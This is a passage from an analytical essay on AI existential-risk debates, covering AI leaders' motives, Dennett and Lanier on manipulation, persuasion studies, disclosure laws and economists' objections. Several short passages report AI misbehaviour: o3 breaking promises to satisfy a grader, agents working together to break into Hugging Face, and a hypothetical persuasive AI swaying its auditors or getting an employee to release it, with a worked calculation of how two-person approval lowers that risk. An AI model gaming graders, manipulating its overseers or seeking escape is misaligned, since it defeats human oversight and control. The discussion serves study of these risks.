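Alexander's evidence about the leaders' past includes a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, debated the danger with Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not yet work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped rival developers could cooperate on safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money. In a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman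 had also described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

This chronology rules out the idea that these men invented the fear to sell their products, but business may now influence when they express it or which remedies they favour. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar mixture of motives in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they removed competition. The head of an AI company can have both moral and commercial motives.

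Recent events lend some support to the claim that a plot would be foolish. Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's latest proposals were poorly received outside his company. But companies sometimes pursue foolish strategies, and the intended audience may be investors. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing ahead of its stock market listing, which said the company might imminently see "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A safety advocate reads this as an alarm and an investor may read it as good news, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Companies also have legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of.

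Sacks argued that if AI companies were sincere, they would slow down on their own, since they do not need Washington's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). The companies have done a little of this. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and Anthropic voluntarily adopted some of Amodei's proposals. But a company that stops alone loses customers, and its rivals build much the same system a few months later. A worried company would therefore ask for a rule that binds everyone, but so would a company that hoped to capture its regulator.

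The proposals include outside audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, and government power to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The wait would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up. The power to block releases is closer to the power the Civil Aeronautics Board had, and incumbents could abuse it in the same way.

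Opponents of regulation have financial interests too. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted the criticism of safety advocates into nine lines of attack. All nine spiked right after Coxon resigned, and many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. The timing alone does not show coordination, since such a widely reported resignation would have provoked critics anyway. Nvidia also gains from rapid AI development because it sells the chips. Its chief executive argued against any slowdown and advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Anyone who dismisses the warnings because of the money behind them should discount these reassurances for the same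 reason.

### What the incentives do explain

Incentives explain a good deal about how companies talk about the risk. A chief executive can discuss a future superintelligence without discussing the company's current contracts or data centres. The Associated Press pointed out in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the warnings of September 2026 came shortly before the midterm elections and the companies' expected stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the reporter that existential risk had again drawn attention away from present dangers, such as military systems that already kill people.

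Commercial incentives also influence which safety work gets done. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, argues that much of what companies call alignment solves the old problem of building a product that people will pay for. Training a chatbot to be helpful and polite improves sales, whereas research on controlling systems that do not exist yet earns nothing for now. Companies that fear misaligned AI may therefore still underinvest in preventing it.

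Incentives help explain why people who say that AI could kill everyone continue to build it. Amodei wrote that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they could reduce the risk across the whole industry. It is convenient for a founder to believe that dangerous technology is safest in his own hands, and the founders of rival companies have believed the same of themselves. The second step in Carlsmith's version of the core argument is that there are strong incentives to build such systems, so critics who attribute the race to profit have given a reason to accept that step.

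## Dennett and Lanier on counterfeit people and manipulation

Like Ted Chiang, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier worried about what people do with computers. Their main fear was manipulation. Dennett thought that software posing as people would destroy the trust a free society needs, and Lanier thinks we might use AI to drive one another mad. Neither rejected the extinction argument outright, though both have a reputation for rejecting it.

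### Counterfeit money and counterfeit people

Dennett's essay "The Problem With Counterfeit People", published in The Atlantic in May 2023, begins with counterfeit money, which societies have long punished severely because false notes make people doubt the real ones. AI now lets almost anyone create software that passes for a human online, and Dennett thought this would damage trust between people in the same way. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his claim that these counterfeit people are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

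A few fakes can do a lot of damage. Suppose you gain £20 from dealing with an honest stranger online but lose £1,000 from dealing with a fake one. You gain on average only if fewer than about one stranger in 50 is fake. Above that level, you are better off ignoring them all, even if nearly all are honest.

Dennett's larger concern was democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed. People instinctively treat anything that talks sensibly as a person with beliefs and wishes. Fake people can use this instinct to hold our attention and exploit our fears, which gives power to the companies and governments that control them. Dennett expected citizens either to accept policies that made them easier to manipulate or to stop paying attention, and in either case their consent would mean little.

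Dennett also made an evolutionary argument. Software reproduces when people copy it, so the versions best at getting people to copy them will spread, and he thought we might lose control of them. If so, the machines that Pinker contrasts with evolved creatures could start evolving after their release. For now, companies decide which models to run, so selection mostly favours models that please customers.

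Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings, and photocopiers that detect it will not copy the note. Dennett wanted AI products to carry a similar watermark, and he wanted the law to punish anyone who made counterfeit people or passed them on. Companies would be liable for the harm even without proof of negligence, and their executives would risk life in prison.

Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* (2024) objects that it is unclear what the ban would punish. The analogy is weak here because hardly anyone has a good reason to print money, but people have plenty of good reasons to simulate a person, such as writing a game or rehearsing a difficult conversation. A workable law would have to punish deception while still permitting imitation. Watermarks are also easier to defeat in text than on paper money, since someone can reword the text or run a downloadable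 model that doesn't add them.

### Dennett's earlier essays and his signature

In 2015 Dennett's view was closer to Pinker's. Answering the same Edge question about machines that think, he suggested that the singularity was an urban legend, and said that alarm about it distracted people from a nearer danger, which was that they were handing decisions to machines that lacked understanding. He thought each step made sense, since a satellite navigator is better than most people at finding the way, but together the steps could leave civilisation dependent on systems with far more authority than competence. The Singapore Consensus describes a similar gradual loss of control, except that Dennett was worried about unintelligent machines.

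In his chapter of the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Dennett argued that the world has enough conscious agents and needs intelligent tools instead. He thought an artificial colleague would be hard to hold responsible, because software with backup copies has little to fear from punishment and so cannot make a credible promise. He wanted designers to stop adding humanlike touches that hide a system's shortcomings. He also proposed a reversed Turing test, in which human operators would have to find a system's weaknesses before being licensed to use it.

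In June 2023 the philosopher Eric Schliesser, on the blog Crooked Timber (2023), treated Dennett's warning as competing with the idea that AI could cause extinction. Dennett had already signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement by then. The center verified signatures by email or personal contact, so his name was probably not included by mistake.

Dennett may have signed without accepting the core argument. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, then explained on his blog that he did not expect AI to cause extinction and had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Dennett's essay likewise describes the end of freedom and civilisation, but not everyone's death. Still, he signed the statement two weeks after warning that we might lose control of AI, so he no longer regarded the danger as an urban legend.

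### Lanier's human collaboration

In *There Is No A.I.*, published in The New Yorker in April 2023, Lanier recommends thinking of AI "as a tool, not a creature". He describes a model like GPT-4 as a form of social collaboration, like a much larger Wikipedia whose contents a program has mashed together using statistics. He says nobody can be sure whether the software has a mind, but he objects on practical grounds to treating it as a mysterious being, because doing so makes people worse at managing it.

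Lanier's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software that sometimes counteracted the pilots' commands and caused two fatal crashes. He blames the software less than the way Boeing sold the plane, documented it and trained pilots to fly it. The pilots could not control a system that nobody had properly explained to them.

Lanier fears for human sanity. *Will AI make us crazy?* (Stover, 2023) quotes his remark to The Guardian that people could "die through insanity, essentially" after using technology to become unintelligible to one another. In one of his scenarios, a hostile government sends everybody convincing videos of their relatives being tortured, and chaos follows even though people soon learn the videos are fake.

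Lanier accepts that AI could lead to human extinction, but doubts that an alien machine would cause it. He told UnHerd in 2023, "I'm not anti-doomist", and said we could "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". He had refused to sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought the letter mystified the technology. He asked how anyone could define harm or choose the right regulation if AI is an alien entity.

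Lanier's preferred remedy is "data dignity", which means tracing each output to the people whose work influenced it most, and crediting or paying them. If a chatbot became menacing, its operators might use this tracing to find that it was imitating a soap opera, then adjust its training material. Lanier also wants labels on deepfakes and on messages from artificial people. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reports on Lanier's appearance on the StarTalk podcast in June 2026 and thinks his ideas have grown more prescient.

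Tracing outputs to people works best when a model is imitating them. Developers now also reward models for solving problems, which can produce behaviour with no obvious human source. Listing the writers OpenAI's o3 learned from would not explain why it became more likely to break promises to satisfy a grader. A record of sources would help honest people prove that their videos were real, but it would not stop a liar whose software keeps no record.

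### AI against expert persuaders

Dennett and Lanier both assume that AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance.

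| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by less than 7.

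The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the coached debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds persuaded them about equally well. This supports Dennett's worry about informed consent, because a persuader who doesn't care about the truth can make false claims and lose little persuasive power.

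When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations, but Dennett and Lanier were more worried about software that influences people in everyday life. In May 2025, for example, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

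In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to study a subtler version of this. Registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

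The covert campaign moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive scale combining three questions did show a small covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert effect was small partly because many people never received the message. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. The covert instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people reached. Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the overall effect,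 but left it at about a fifth of the open conversation's. The messages were also weak, since a passing remark is less convincing than a sustained argument.

Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

These results count against the fear that a company could quietly change a nation's views by changing its chatbot's instructions. They are less reassuring about subjects that users raise themselves. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. The participants' views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations compared with those of people who got a balanced account, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas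 a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

### Disclosure laws

Parts of Dennett's remedy are now law in the European Union. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, sound and video. Providers of systems already on the market got a short extension to add the marks. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is one. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

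Since 2019, California has banned using undisclosed bots to deceive people about a purchase or a vote. Since January 2026, it has also required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. China has required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025.

These laws deal with counterfeit people better than with manipulation. Everyone in the covert experiment knew the chatbot was a machine, but they did not know what its makers had told it to do. Labels may not weaken an argument either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which messages labelled as AI-generated were no less persuasive.

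Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same political questions and look for changes in its answers. They would need to pose as users with different opinions, since a chatbot that argues against each user's view might look balanced on average.

### Manipulation and premise 4

Manipulation can be an alternative to the core argument because it does not require a superintelligence or a misaligned machine. People with ordinary ambitions could use present systems to deceive voters. Manipulation would be an existential risk only if the damage were permanent, which is the least developed part of Dennett's and Lanier's case. They explain how people might lose their trust or their sanity, but not why later generations could never recover. West Germany built a free press after twelve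 years of Nazi propaganda, but only once the regime had lost a war. A government that used AI for propaganda and policing might be harder to remove.

Manipulation can also support premise 4, the claim that AI systems could prevail against human resistance. An AI without human helpers might be powerless, as Pinker says, but a persuasive AI could recruit some. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system might influence the people who audit it.

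The weak results of covert persuasion are not very reassuring here, because voters rarely discuss basic income with a chatbot, while an auditor may spend hours discussing the very subject on which the system has reason to mislead. But shifting a stranger's opinion of a policy by 13 points is much easier than persuading an engineer to commit a crime. Auditors can also take their time, consult colleagues and limit the length of the system's answers, and such a limit removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters.

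An AI trying to escape would not need to persuade most people. Suppose any one of 20 employees could release it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving in. The chance that at least one gives in is 64 per cent. If the company puts them in ten fixed pairs and requires both members of a pair to agree, the chance of release falls to about 2.5 per cent. This assumes the two decide independently, which they may not do if the first to give in starts arguing for the AI's release.

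## Economists' objections to AI existential risk

Economists have examined whether interest rates reflect a fear of extinction from AI, bet on whether extinction will happen, and included the risk in models of growth. The four best-known sceptics among them make quite different arguments. Three of them, Tyler Cowen, Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, teach at George Mason University. The fourth, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics.

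### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen set out his view in March 2023 on his blog, Marginal Revolution, and The Free Press later reprinted the essay. Cowen (2023) begins by saying that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with little radical technological change and a dominant United States to keep them fairly safe. AI is about to end the first of these conditions, and the second is under strain. The rest of the argument has three steps:

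1. Nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical technology. The printing press led to the scientific revolution, but also to Mao's Red Book, and no one in Gutenberg's time foresaw either.
2. The right response is therefore "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely. Extinction is one of these distant possibilities. It seems likelier than it is because destruction is easy to describe, while the ways in which a society might adapt are not.
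3. Keeping things as they are is not an option, because AI is coming anyway. If the United States waits, it may get a Chinese version of the alignment problem instead.

Cowen still favours research on alignment and has funded some of it. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he says that his view is "not far from" Pinker's and quotes Pinker's complaint that the pessimists build long chains of dubious assumptions, each of which adds to our ignorance. Carlsmith already allows for this in his version of the core argument by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and he still arrives at more than 10 per cent.

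Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He wrote that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people wouldn't know what to expect, but nobody would conclude that it was safe. One could list a hundred things the aliens might want and give each a 1 per cent chance, but the resulting probabilities would depend on how finely one divided the list.

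History doesn't provide an obvious starting probability. No major invention has killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but Alexander pointed out that each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it, which would put the risk near 100 per cent. He estimated the risk at 33 per cent and complained that Cowen had given no number.

Alexander is right about step 2. If each of a hundred scenarios has a 1 per cent chance and twenty of them end in extinction, extinction has a 20 per cent chance. His own rule of assigning 50 per cent under total ignorance has a similar defect. It gives different answers depending on how one divides up the future, since extinction, permanent dictatorship and lasting prosperity cannot each have a 50 per cent chance.

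Cowen called the reply "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links*. He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that "this is all happening anyway". According to Cowen, Alexander had also left out China, the possibility that people cannot make AI safer until they have seen more of it, and Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's term for situations in which nobody knows the odds.

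The complaint is fair, because Cowen's essay was mainly about what to do. But not knowing the odds is no reason to press on. Under one well-known rule for such cases, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which for AI would usually mean caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, also questioned the premise. He wrote on his blog, For Our Posterity, that Cowen had thought recent AI progress unpredictable too, but that the people who did predict it were now worried about control.

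That leaves step 3, which someone who accepts all four premises of the core argument could still endorse. Cowen returned to it in March 2026 in a column that The Free Press titled "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". Suppose that, compared with slowing down, racing raises the chance that the United States builds the leading system from 50 to 80 per cent, and the chance that people lose control of that system, whoever builds it, from 10 to 30 per cent. Racing then raises the chance that the leading system is both American and under control from 45 to 56 per cent, but lowers the chance that anyone controls it from 90 to 70 per cent. So the case for racing depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with losing control, and Cowen doesn't make that comparison in his essay.

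Cowen's tone in 2026 was calm. In *July 2026 links*, Sumner (2026) quotes him comparing AI systems to pets, which live with people to the benefit of both. Cowen didn't expect this relationship to change soon, but said "it may not be that way forever."

### Betting against the market

Cowen also tests pessimists by asking whether they are short the market, meaning they hold investments that gain when prices fall. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he describes asking this at a conference in Berkeley. Many answered that nobody can collect on a bet on the apocalypse. Cowen replied that prices should fall as signs of trouble appear, so a pessimist could profit before the end. Several then insisted that the end would come as a complete surprise. Cowen argued that they were therefore predicting that neither events nor their own arguments would persuade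 any more investors, which he took as a sign of a weak argument.

This is awkward for anyone who expects no warning at all, but it doesn't follow that other pessimists should bet against shares. Suppose an investor sees a 25 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and a 75 per cent chance that it triples the value of AI companies. What she owns won't matter if everyone dies, so she only has to consider the case in which people survive and AI shares do very well. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), a reposted essay, attributes this argument to those who think worried people should buy AI shares. Strange Loop Canon points out that a short seller also has to get the timing right, because a bet against prices can fail even if they eventually collapse.

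In September 2026, Cowen was still challenging people worried about AI risk to name investable predictions. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that the advice he had received from safety advocates was mostly optimistic about the market. Some of it, such as "buy Nvidia", had paid off well. This is evidence that the advocates understood how fast AI would grow, which bears on premise 1, but it isn't evidence about alignment.

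### The interest-rate test

Share prices are a poor test because AI could raise profits and also end the world. Interest rates are better, at least in theory, because both prospects should push them the same way. A simple version of the standard formula is

r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and ρ is impatience, the extra reward people want just for waiting. The growth rate of consumption is g, and γ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. The yearly chance of extinction is h. People who may not live to spend their savings also want more interest.

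With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1 and g at 2 per cent, the interest rate is 3 per cent. Other beliefs give other rates, all in per cent a year:

| Belief | ρ | γg | h | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes nothing | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| A 5 per cent chance of extinction every year | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| A one-in-three chance of extinction, spread over 30 years | 1 | 2 | 1.35 | 4.35 |
| A 10 per cent chance of extinction, spread over 30 years | 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 3.35 |
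| AI raises growth to 10 per cent, with no risk | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed the test in January 2023. In an extract published in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), they noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They reasoned that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time, or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), an academic paper based on the argument, added evidence that long-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. The test depends on that relationship holding in practice.

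The yield on 30-year inflation-protected American government bonds has since risen, from about 1.5 per cent in January 2023 to about 2.5 per cent in mid-2025. If fear of extinction explained the whole rise, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction within 30 years by about 26 percentage points. But government deficits and higher central bank rates are more ordinary explanations. Long-term yields also tended to fall in the weeks after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Under the theory, they should have risen if the releases had made investors expect a boom or a catastrophe sooner.

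The table shows that the test can detect only large effects on interest rates. Investors who expected growth of 10 per cent, or a 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction, would drive rates far above anything seen since 2023. A 10 per cent chance of extinction spread over 30 years would add only about a third of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from the effects of an ordinary change in government borrowing. The low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect an explosion of growth or imminent doom, but weak evidence about a risk of the size Carlsmith describes.

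Economists also dispute the formula. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the same goods, saving becomes less attractive. But if it brings something that no one can buy today, such as a drug that adds decades of life, people have a reason to save for it. People who expect AI to take their jobs may also save more, and both kinds of saving would push interest rates down.

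Other effects push interest rates up. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that people who are rich when transformative AI arrives will control more of its labour. Each household therefore wants to own as much capital as it can beforehand, and will lend only at a high rate. In this model, one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without the competition for capital. The Overshoot argued in 2026 that the effect of faster productivity growth on interest rates was far from clear, because it depends partly on how much capital the new technology needs.

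Markets could also be wrong about extinction. Usually an investor who spots a mispriced asset can make money by trading against the mistake, and the trading corrects the price. But a person who thinks h is 5 per cent when market prices imply zero can only borrow at 3 per cent and spend the money now, or bet that other investors will come to agree with her. Lenders limit how much she can borrow. The bet could pay well, because the price of a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end falls by about a quarter if its rate goes from 3 to 4 per cent. But it pays nothing if extinction comes before other investors change their minds. Investors therefore have much less reason to estimate this probability correctly than to predict next year's inflation.

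### Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky

In January 2017, Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects misaligned AI to end the world, that it would not do so by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars up front because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended. If Caplan wins, Yudkowsky must pay him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets.

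The bet is in effect a loan that Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if everyone dies. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to a real interest rate of about 5.5 per cent. If he could otherwise borrow at a real rate of 1 per cent, he gains on average only if the chance of doom by 2030 is above about 43 per cent. If he could otherwise borrow only at 5.5 per cent, he gains with any chance above zero. So the bet doesn't reveal his estimate of that chance, and a bet made as a joke for 100 dollars may reveal even less.

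Caplan would win his bet if any of the core argument's four premises fails, or if all four hold but the catastrophe comes after the bet ends. His survival until 2030 would count heavily against someone who was nearly certain of doom by then, but only slightly against someone who put the chance at 10 per cent, since that person also expected Caplan to win.

Caplan has a worse record of predicting AI's abilities. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his economics midterm, he bet that no AI would earn an A on at least five of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm two months later, and he said he would probably lose. Like Pinker, he had underestimated how quickly larger models would improve.

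Caplan is friendlier than Cowen to the community around Yudkowsky. In *What's Wrong With the Rationality Community*, a post on Bet On It, he quotes Cowen calling the community "just another kind of religion" in an interview with Ezra Klein, and says he disagreed with most of what Cowen said there.

### Growth against extinction

In the EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (May 2023), Cowen said that people worried about AI existential risk needed to make a more convincing case. He wanted a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. He said scientists had published many models of climate change and Covid, which people could test against data.

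In "The AI Dilemma", published that year, the Stanford economist Charles Jones instead modelled how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his main example AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of killing everyone. People can run it for as long as they like and then stop, which ends both the growth and the risk.

The solution depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. Jones takes a year of life to be worth about six times a year's consumption at present, in line with what people pay to avoid dangers. At that value, running AI for the first year brings a gain worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6 per cent, so people should begin. As people get richer, they value extra goods less and life more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten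 times a year's consumption, because at that point the gain equals the loss.

How soon that happens depends on γ, the same number as in the interest-rate formula:

| γ | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2 per cent |

With γ at 1, people never tire of greater wealth and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2 or more, which many economists find more realistic, they stop using AI after a few years. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss in the first year would be 12 per cent and nobody should start using it, whatever γ is.

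The result changes if AI also improves medicine. Suppose AI could cut a person's yearly chance of dying from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, doubling her life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If she cared only about her life expectancy, she would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate extinction in exchange. Jones found that people with a high γ also accept far more risk when AI saves lives, because they are then risking their lives for longer lives rather than for more goods. The calculation counts only people alive today, and anyone who also values future generations should accept much less risk.

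Jones's later paper, "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?" (2025), compares the danger with Covid, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to deal with a risk of death of about 0.3 per cent. Jones concluded that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing AI risk could be justified without giving any weight to future generations. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner went further in "The Economics of p(doom)", finding that in some cases people would prefer never to build transformative AI. The newsletter Faster, Please! summed up its reading of their paper as "Shut it down", although it usually argues for faster technological progress.

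Cowen could correctly say that these economists assume the chance of extinction rather than derive it, and their models can't persuade someone who puts it at one in a million. But the models do show that a risk of a few per cent is enough to change what people should do, so Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" is too vague to support his advice to take the plunge. A November column on Advisor Perspectives (2023) argued against slowing AI down, but conceded that anyone who starts from some chance of extinction and weighs it against the gains in productivity, as "one Stanford economist" had done, will "still end up pretty scared."

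Cowen's demand is also hard to meet because an AI takeover, like any unprecedented event, offers no past data for testing a model. Climate modellers can test theirs on past temperatures. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, offered an explanation for economists' silence. He said the standard tools of economics suit small changes and risks with a price, and that economists are less comfortable with unlikely events of enormous scale.

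### Hanson on sudden takeoff and changing values

Hanson is the economist who has argued with safety advocates the longest. In 2008 he debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world within days or weeks. Hanson thought it could not. He argued that AI progress comes from many small improvements that developers make in different places and that soon spread to their rivals, so no single system gets far enough ahead to defeat all the others.

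Hanson returned to the question in 2023 and listed what the feared scenario requires. One system has to find a method of improving itself that works far better than anyone else's and keeps working over a huge range. Its owners have to miss this or fail to act. The system must also turn from a tool into an agent with aims of its own, and it must be willing to destroy people for those aims. Hanson considered each of these unlikely and the combination even less likely.

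He expects rapid change. In his research on economic history, he estimates that the world economy doubled about every thousand years in the farming age and about every fifteen years in the industrial age. He thinks it could double every few weeks or months in the next age. He expects the whole economy to speed up together, with property and law still in place, so people who own shares could live comfortably on the proceeds.

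This is a serious objection to stories about a single machine, but it does less to show that people would stay in control. An economy that doubled every month would give governments very little time to respond. Systems that compete with one another might still share an interest in ignoring human owners who contribute nothing. We also can't assume that many systems will keep each other in check, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together.

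Hanson also suggests, in his 2023 essay "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear", that people who dread AI mostly dread the future. Just as our values would shock our distant ancestors, the values of our distant descendants would shock us even if nobody ever built an AI. In his view, AI would only make this change in values happen sooner. He regards advanced AI systems as descendants too, since they will have learned from us, and thinks it is prejudiced to want to keep them permanently under our control.

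The argument works well against people who want the future to share their present opinions. But our ancestors' values disappeared because their children gradually came to disagree with them. If machines killed everyone, the change would have nothing to do with disagreement. Hanson can answer that he doesn't expect machines to kill us, but then he is relying on his first argument.

Hanson has still proposed a safeguard. Developers would have to carry insurance, and a company whose system caused harm would pay extra damages if the accident looked like a step towards runaway self-improvement. This would put a price on the danger in advance, which markets can't do for extinction itself. In recent years he has worried more about two dangers that would exist without AI, namely falling birth rates and what he calls cultural drift, the possibility that the world's cultures are losing the habits that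 let them survive.

### Acemoglu and present harms

Acemoglu takes AI's dangers more seriously than the other three. MIT News quotes him as saying that AI is "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced", but he adds that the risk is not mainly that superintelligent machines will rule over us. He fears that AI will weaken people's ability to learn, experiment and share knowledge. He and Pascual Restrepo study when machines replace workers and when they create new tasks that raise workers' value. Acemoglu thinks companies put too much effort into replacement.

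In 2021 Daron Acemoglu argued in The Washington Post that the AI we should fear is already here, because it displaces workers and lets companies and governments watch and manipulate people. Scott Alexander answered in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* on Astral Codex Ten. He said the article argued only that AI does bad things now, yet ended as if it had disproved the claim that a future superintelligence could be dangerous. He added that people worried about present AI and people worried about superintelligence had worked hard to cooperate, notably at the Asilomar Conference, where they agreed on a joint statement of principles.

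Alexander's point about logic is sound, since both dangers can be real. Three years later, Acemoglu gave a better reason. In *The AI safety debate is all wrong*, Acemoglu (2024) argues that talk of superintelligence is itself harmful. The more people discuss how such a machine might act, he says, the more the public will believe that it is imminent. Investors then pour in money, and executives get "another free pass". A person could accept this claim about the debate's effects without thinking any of the four premises false. The claim can also be tested. By 2026 talk of extinction had brought AI companies political trouble and proposals for strict rules as well as investment, so executives did not get an unconditional free pass.

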